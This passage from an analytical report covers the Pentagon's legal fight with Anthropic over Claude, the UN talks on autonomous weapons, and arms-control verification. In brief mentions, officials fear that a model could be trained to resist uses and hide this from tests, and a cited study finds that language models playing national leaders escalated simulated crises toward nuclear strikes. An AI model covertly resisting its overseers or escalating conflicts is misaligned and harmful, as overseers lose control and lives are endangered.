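| 27 August | California | Rules against the wider ban and the label under the other law |
| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Rita Lin, the judge in California, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. In his four-page justification for the label, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after Hegseth signed the decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a saboteur. The government had also stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, because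 the company has no access to models once the Pentagon has installed them. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential to the Pentagon. In April it had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered sabotage and similar threats, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to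 rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

In mid-July the Air Force told several of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told them that they did not have to do so immediately, though the litigation could change this. The Pentagon itself continued to remove Claude, and the BBC reported in early October that the removal was complete.

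Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems but do not let it bar contractors from all other business with Anthropic. By late November, the full appeals court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), a legal analysis of 20 November, predicts that the court probably will, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The label was therefore still in force at the start of December.

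### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic control, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. If each supplier adds its own conditions, officers have to follow different private rules for every product they use. Terms such as "autonomous warfare" are also vague. A ship's close-in gun can fire without a human decision, and a commander should not have to ask a company's lawyers whether software that supports it is allowed.

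Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions. That would be unworkable under missile attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a company creates too much uncertainty if it supplies a critical system and keeps control over lawful uses.

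The government also worries that Anthropic could train future versions of Claude to resist uses the company objects to, and that tests might not reveal this. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model. In June, Trump addressed part of the problem more directly by barring all suppliers from disabling or altering, without approval, a model that the armed forces depend on.

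Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its product fails. An engineer who thinks a bridge can carry ten tonnes should not certify it for fifty just because the customer says heavy lorries are legal. Legality is also a weak safeguard when technology has moved faster than the law. Legislators had little reason to forbid agencies from reading everything that millions of people write, because no agency has enough analysts to do so, but AI could do much of the reading. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

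The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for its payroll. The Pentagon also said it did not want the uses Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who had the right to set the limits.

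Many people in the industry sided with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a joint brief in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations, which represent companies that could face the same treatment, filed another. One of the associations, CCIA, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

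Opponents of military AI complain instead that Anthropic refused very little. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the armed forces had used Claude in connection with an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International says the strike killed 156 people. Amodei added that such a use would not have broken Anthropic's limits. Those limits required a human to decide to attack, but allowed Claude to help choose the target.

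### Why one company's refusal changes so little

A supplier's refusal slows military AI only if the military cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere. Otherwise, the military has to pay for the switch and use the next best model until it catches up with the one it lost. The leading American models are close in quality and overtake one another every few months. The Pentagon also kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, including in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

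Maven's work continued, and the main change was which companies were paid for it. By September, it was running on models from companies other than Anthropic. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael was not a neutral judge, because he had led the fight against Anthropic.

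A joint refusal would be harder to get around than a single company's, but the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If each of four companies had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, all four would refuse only one time in 16. Even then, the armed forces could download an open-weight model that is only months behind the best closed ones.

For a company that truly opposes a military use of its AI, the choice resembles a stag hunt. It would refuse if it were sure all the others would too, but if it refuses alone, it loses the contract without preventing the use. A company that mainly wants the money is in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains by selling regardless of what its competitors do. The joint brief from OpenAI and Google staff suggests that employees can push several companies in the same direction at once, but they have not yet gotten the companies to refuse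 together.

The sanctions made refusal far more expensive than losing a contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The government noted that investors had since valued the company more highly, but Lin thought this was because she had blocked the measures. Other suppliers now know that a dispute over two clauses can threaten their whole business.

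Anthropic's refusal also did not affect most investment. The Pentagon's spending on drones did not depend on Claude, and its spending on military AI moved to other companies. Civilian customers kept paying Anthropic and its competitors for better models, which the armed forces can adapt later. Competition among suppliers can keep military AI advancing even without a foreign rival, because each company expects another to take any work it turns down.

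### Delays, exceptions and rivals' limits

Replacing Claude was slow. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). About 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order. Contractors' trade associations told Lin that companies had lost contracts and had to redesign products that relied on Claude.

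The next refusal will probably cause less delay. Michael called relying on one model a mistake and said the first priority was to have several. A military that can switch suppliers in a day loses little when one refuses, so Anthropic's refusal may have weakened the bargaining position of the next company to object.

The August reprieve for contractors shows that removing a supplier can be harder than replacing it in the Pentagon's own systems. Courts and practical difficulties may both have contributed to the reprieve. The Pentagon had not changed its position, however, and in early September a senior official reaffirmed the blacklist after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

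Rivals' contracts are some evidence that the refusal had an effect. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI said it added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. If these terms are effective, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic.

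The wording OpenAI published forbids its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy does not ban such weapons, and officials can change it. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo, though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer. Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

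Anthropic had the most leverage where it had no close competitor. Despite the ban, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, kept testing its Mythos model to look for flaws in American military networks and in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A recently departed senior official told the New York Times that giving up Mythos completely would be like "unilateral disarmament". Fear of rivals thus made it harder for the Pentagon to remove Anthropic as a supplier. But Anthropic had never objected to offensive cyber operations, and other companies have tended to match such models within months.

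## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Only governments could set a limit that every AI supplier had to respect. Since 2013 they have discussed one such limit, on autonomous weapons, in Geneva. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the convention as a framework. Its specific rules are in five protocols, each on one category of weapon.

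The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. If each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only 28 per cent of the time. The parties adopted their most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, in 2003.

### Thirteen years of talks

In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which began the following year. A formal expert group first met in 2017. In 2019 it produced eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles are not binding, and in 2021 the parties failed to agree on negotiating a treaty.

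In 2023 the countries in the talks asked the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a list of voluntary advice, so countries that disagreed about the goal could still work on the same draft. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 countries held that view.

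The experts finished their work that month, although Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, had reported doubts that they would agree on anything. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised by Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, American and Russian diplomats used a closed meeting on the final day to cut requirements that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably, and that their users consider ethics. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

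They also removed a requirement that humans review targets chosen by AI before an attack. This may have been the most important cut, because the requirement would have covered targeting software such as Maven. Tan reports the cut for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in portraying the US as obstructive. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of the same investigation by the Indian news agency IANS, also reports it.

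Several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, so the United States was refusing to accept internationally some of what it already required of its own forces. It may have wanted to stay free to change those requirements. In June Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published a new version.

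### The decision of 21 November 2026

The parties met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported in October that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had instead proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

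Russia disrupted the opening day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

The text then became weaker almost every time it reappeared on the screen. The table follows Løvold's account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies report the same result.

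| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
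| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

By 2:00 the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates heard that Russian negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

States now have until 2028 to develop the instrument, but they have not agreed on whether it will be binding or what it will prohibit. A binding protocol would need another consensus decision, so either Russia or the United States could still block it. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chair, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Another, quoted in Geo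 News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), took comfort that a protocol "remains a possibility".

That possibility looks small unless Russia or the United States changes its position. Supporters of a treaty may have a better chance if they take the draft to a forum where no country has a veto, a step that some observers and former military officials suggested to Reuters. Campaigning governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the CCW had disappointed them. Both treaties gained more than a hundred members, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

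Fear of a neighbour can also lead states to abandon a ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

### Votes and signatures elsewhere

No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. The United States voted against it, though it had not opposed similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, a committee of the General Assembly called for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons.

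| Decision | In favour | Against, abstaining or not signing |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution of November 2025 | 156 | The United States, Russia and Israel voted against; China abstained |
| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | 35 of 85 at the summit | The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign |
| Committee vote of October 2026 | 163 | The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against; nine abstained |

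The summit document had fewer supporters than the resolutions, even though it was also non-binding, so it is hard to treat any of these totals as a measure of willingness to give up weapons. National positions have also shifted. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that China endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in 2023, but not the one in 2024, which the United States signed. By 2026, neither country would endorse the declaration.

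### Why states want limits or resist them

The United States prefers open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. American diplomats have argued for years that existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that more accurate weapons could spare civilians. The present administration also wants America to dominate autonomous weapons, and Hiebert writes that its 2025 national security strategy promises this.

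Russia also says that existing law is enough. In May 2023 a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations cared most about human control, but said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". Israel makes a similar legal argument and sees both military and humanitarian benefits in autonomy. Since around 1990 it has made the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself. A broad ban could cover the Harpy, which Israel has sold for decades.

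China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its 2022 proposal to the Geneva talks distinguished "unacceptable" weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates with no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways its makers did not expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would not cover a drone that can be shut off after launch. Hiebert calls the Chinese position strategically ambiguous and cites research on thousands of Chinese military purchasing requests, which found prototypes that identify and attack targets.

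India voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It wanted the matter to stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and considered a binding treaty premature. Ukraine defends autonomous weapons as a necessity. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Neither country was among the five that voted no in October 2026.

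Supporters of a treaty want to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. They also think time is short. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most of the seven countries that proposed negotiations have no hostile neighbour, which makes restraint less risky for them than for Ukraine.

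The October vote gives little support for the idea that cheap autonomy mainly helps weak states. If that were so, weak states with strong enemies should be the ones resisting limits. North Korea fits this prediction, but the most determined opponents were the United States and Russia, and Iran did not vote against. Pakistan, which faces a larger and richer rival in India, was among the first governments to call for a ban, in 2013. Having the technology predicts resistance better than weakness does, and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also describes the reluctant countries as those that have it.

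However, a weak state's vote in New York doesn't reliably show what it would give up. A government that privately wants autonomous drones can support negotiations without giving anything up while it expects Russia or the United States to block them. Its real preference would become clear only if it had to decide whether to sign a binding text.

### What an inspector would look for

States have to agree on what a limit covers before anyone can check it. In their October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn complain that people use the same terms for a cruise missile that can navigate without GPS and for a machine that selects whom to kill. They think this confusion contributed to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the company's "fully autonomous weapons" were not the same as the department's "autonomous weapon systems". A definition that is too broad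 would cover ships' defensive guns, which no navy will give up, while China's may be so narrow that it covers no existing weapon.

Even if states agreed to ban drones that choose their own human targets, inspecting a captured drone's hardware would not show whether it complied. The camera, computer and radio would be the same whether the software waited for a pilot to mark a target or picked one itself, and an update could change how the software worked after the inspection.

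Banning the parts would not work either, because they come from civilian industry. Vision of Humanity reports that Russia's V2U attack drone identifies targets with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and other machines. Chinese factories make at least 90 per cent of the permanent magnets in drone motors, but the same magnets go into many other products. Software is even harder to restrict. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, and anyone who downloads one can adapt it without telling anyone.

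*Position: AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this with nuclear inspections. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different neutron patterns. Inspectors could measure these to identify a missile without taking it apart.

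Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI has nothing like this. The nearest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model has learned to do from its internal calculations. It does not yet give evidence that all specialists would accept, let alone two hostile governments. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control because diplomats cannot develop such tests. They also concede that it may be too early for formal AI arms control, since governments are still deciding what they want from the technology.

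A simpler proposal is to check how a state used a weapon rather than what the weapon can do. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. A computer would turn the record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. The state would hand over the code at once and keep the record secret. If another government later complained about an attack, investigators could ask to see the record and check whether it matched the code.

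This would stop a state from inventing a human operator months later, but the state could still fake the record at the time or fail to report the attack. It would also provide no information about stockpiled weapons that had never been used in combat. Still, the possibility of an investigation might discourage officers from removing the operator, especially in a small operation with many witnesses.

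Some limits are easier to verify than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people, and restrict where and for how long the rest can operate. Investigators could often tell from wreckage and victims whether a drone had been used against tanks or people on foot, but not always whether a human had chosen the victim.

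### Four agreements that limited weapons

States have agreed to limit weapons many times, sometimes with bitter rivals. These four agreements used very different methods of checking.

| Agreement | What it limited | How states checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, signed 1922 | Battleship and aircraft carrier tonnage in five navies, and the size of ships and guns | Governments exchanged details of new ships; no inspections | About 14 years, until the end of 1936 |
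| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed 1972 | American and Soviet missile defences, at first to two sites each with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and a joint commission | 30 years, until 2002 |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, adopted 1995 | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently | No system of inspection | In force since 1998 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, signed 1993 | Development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections by a permanent organisation | In force since 1997, with serious violations |

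The naval treaty saved money for the United States, Britain and Japan, which were planning fleets that strained their budgets after the First World War. The American secretary of state opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 of his country's large ships. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five American tons, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that naval attachés could easily find, so secret construction would have been difficult. But the navies then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan eventually refused to accept a lower limit, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and was free to build as it liked from 1937.

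When the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, both feared that a missile shield would make the other build more missiles, and neither had a shield that worked well. Satellites made cheating hard to hide. In 1983 the United States found an illegal radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the Soviet government later admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea, not because of Soviet or Russian cheating.

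Armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, because they kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs and had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. The United States cancelled a laser weapon shortly before the parties adopted the protocol. Governments could accept the ban without inspections because a country that cheated would have gained almost nothing.

Poison gas was also of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and Washington and Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. To cover civilian industry, the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even if it has peaceful uses, and lets inspectors visit chemical plants. Its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, in 2023. Its inspection system is the most thorough in this group, but it did not deter Syria, which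 used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 despite the risk of being caught. Britain also blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

### Which kinds of military AI could fit

In all four cases, the main powers thought the limit would save them money or barely weaken them in battle. Where cheating would have mattered, it usually required something large and slow to build. Military AI meets these conditions unevenly.

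Big data centres are the closest equivalent to battleships, since satellites can see them and they take a long time to build. But a limit on government sites such as the Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal would achieve little if an army could rent the same computers from a company. Limiting civilian data centres too would restrict an industry worth trillions of dollars, which neither the United States nor China wants to do.

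Autonomous weapons designed to attack people resemble blinding lasers in that they disgust much of the public and few armies have deployed them openly. A decade ago, generals might have thought they would give up little by accepting a ban. Jamming in Ukraine has made that harder to believe, because it gives both armies a reason to let software finish the attack. Each year of war probably increases what armies would give up under a ban, which supports the campaigners' complaint about delay.

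A narrower rule would be easier to accept. Armies might agree to let software attack tanks, radars and ships by itself but require a person to choose any human target. They would keep most of the benefit that autonomy gives against jamming. But tanks have crews and soldiers travel in civilian cars, so negotiators would need to argue over every category of target.

Numerical limits are poorly suited to drones in general, because the parts are widely available and a workshop that makes farm drones can switch to attack drones much faster than a shipyard can build a battleship. Targeting software is even harder to limit, because it is easy to hide and valuable enough to tempt states to cheat.

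The speed of technical change is another difficulty. Drone designs in Ukraine change within weeks, so a protocol that listed forbidden technology in 2028 would soon be out of date. A rule about the human's role would last longer than a rule about a type of sensor or model. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a somewhat encouraging precedent because it bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, and so also covers poisons invented after states signed it.

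American and Russian behaviour in Geneva does not show exactly what either country would accept. Both might vote against a treaty that nobody can verify, whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of cheating does not so easily explain the removal of language about reliable weapons, because an army should want its weapons to be reliable anyway.

### Nuclear launch decisions and smaller steps

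The United States and China have agreed on one limit outside Geneva. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement created no inspections or penalties and does not legally bind their successors. The limit was easy to accept because neither government was known to want software to launch its missiles, and it may hold for the same reason, like the ban on blinding lasers.

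The statement covers only the final decision. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces and use AI to interpret their sensor data also includes nuclear command and communications. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still depend on software to determine whether enemy missiles were on the way. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which five commercial language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, occasionally to nuclear strikes. Those models are long out of date, but a 2025 study of newer models found similar behaviour.

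States could lower such risks without limiting any weapon. Fujimoto and Benz recommend looking at confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness and cooperation. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, including signals to explain what they were doing. A similar agreement for uncrewed boats and aircraft could help two governments work out whether a collision near Taiwan was an attack or a software fault. Neither government would have to reveal its code or cut its budget.

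Some Americans and Chinese want their governments to go further. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), by an American and a Chinese author, describes steps the two countries could take towards agreeing on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued in Beijing that summer that China and the United States should lead in writing the rules instead of waiting for Europe. Two governments can agree more easily than 128, but Russia would be free to ignore the result.

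Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, spoke at the same event. He considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. This proposal concerns military uses, unlike proposals to pause superintelligence. Each side would need to be able to see the other approaching the thresholds, and no one has yet worked out how to measure them.
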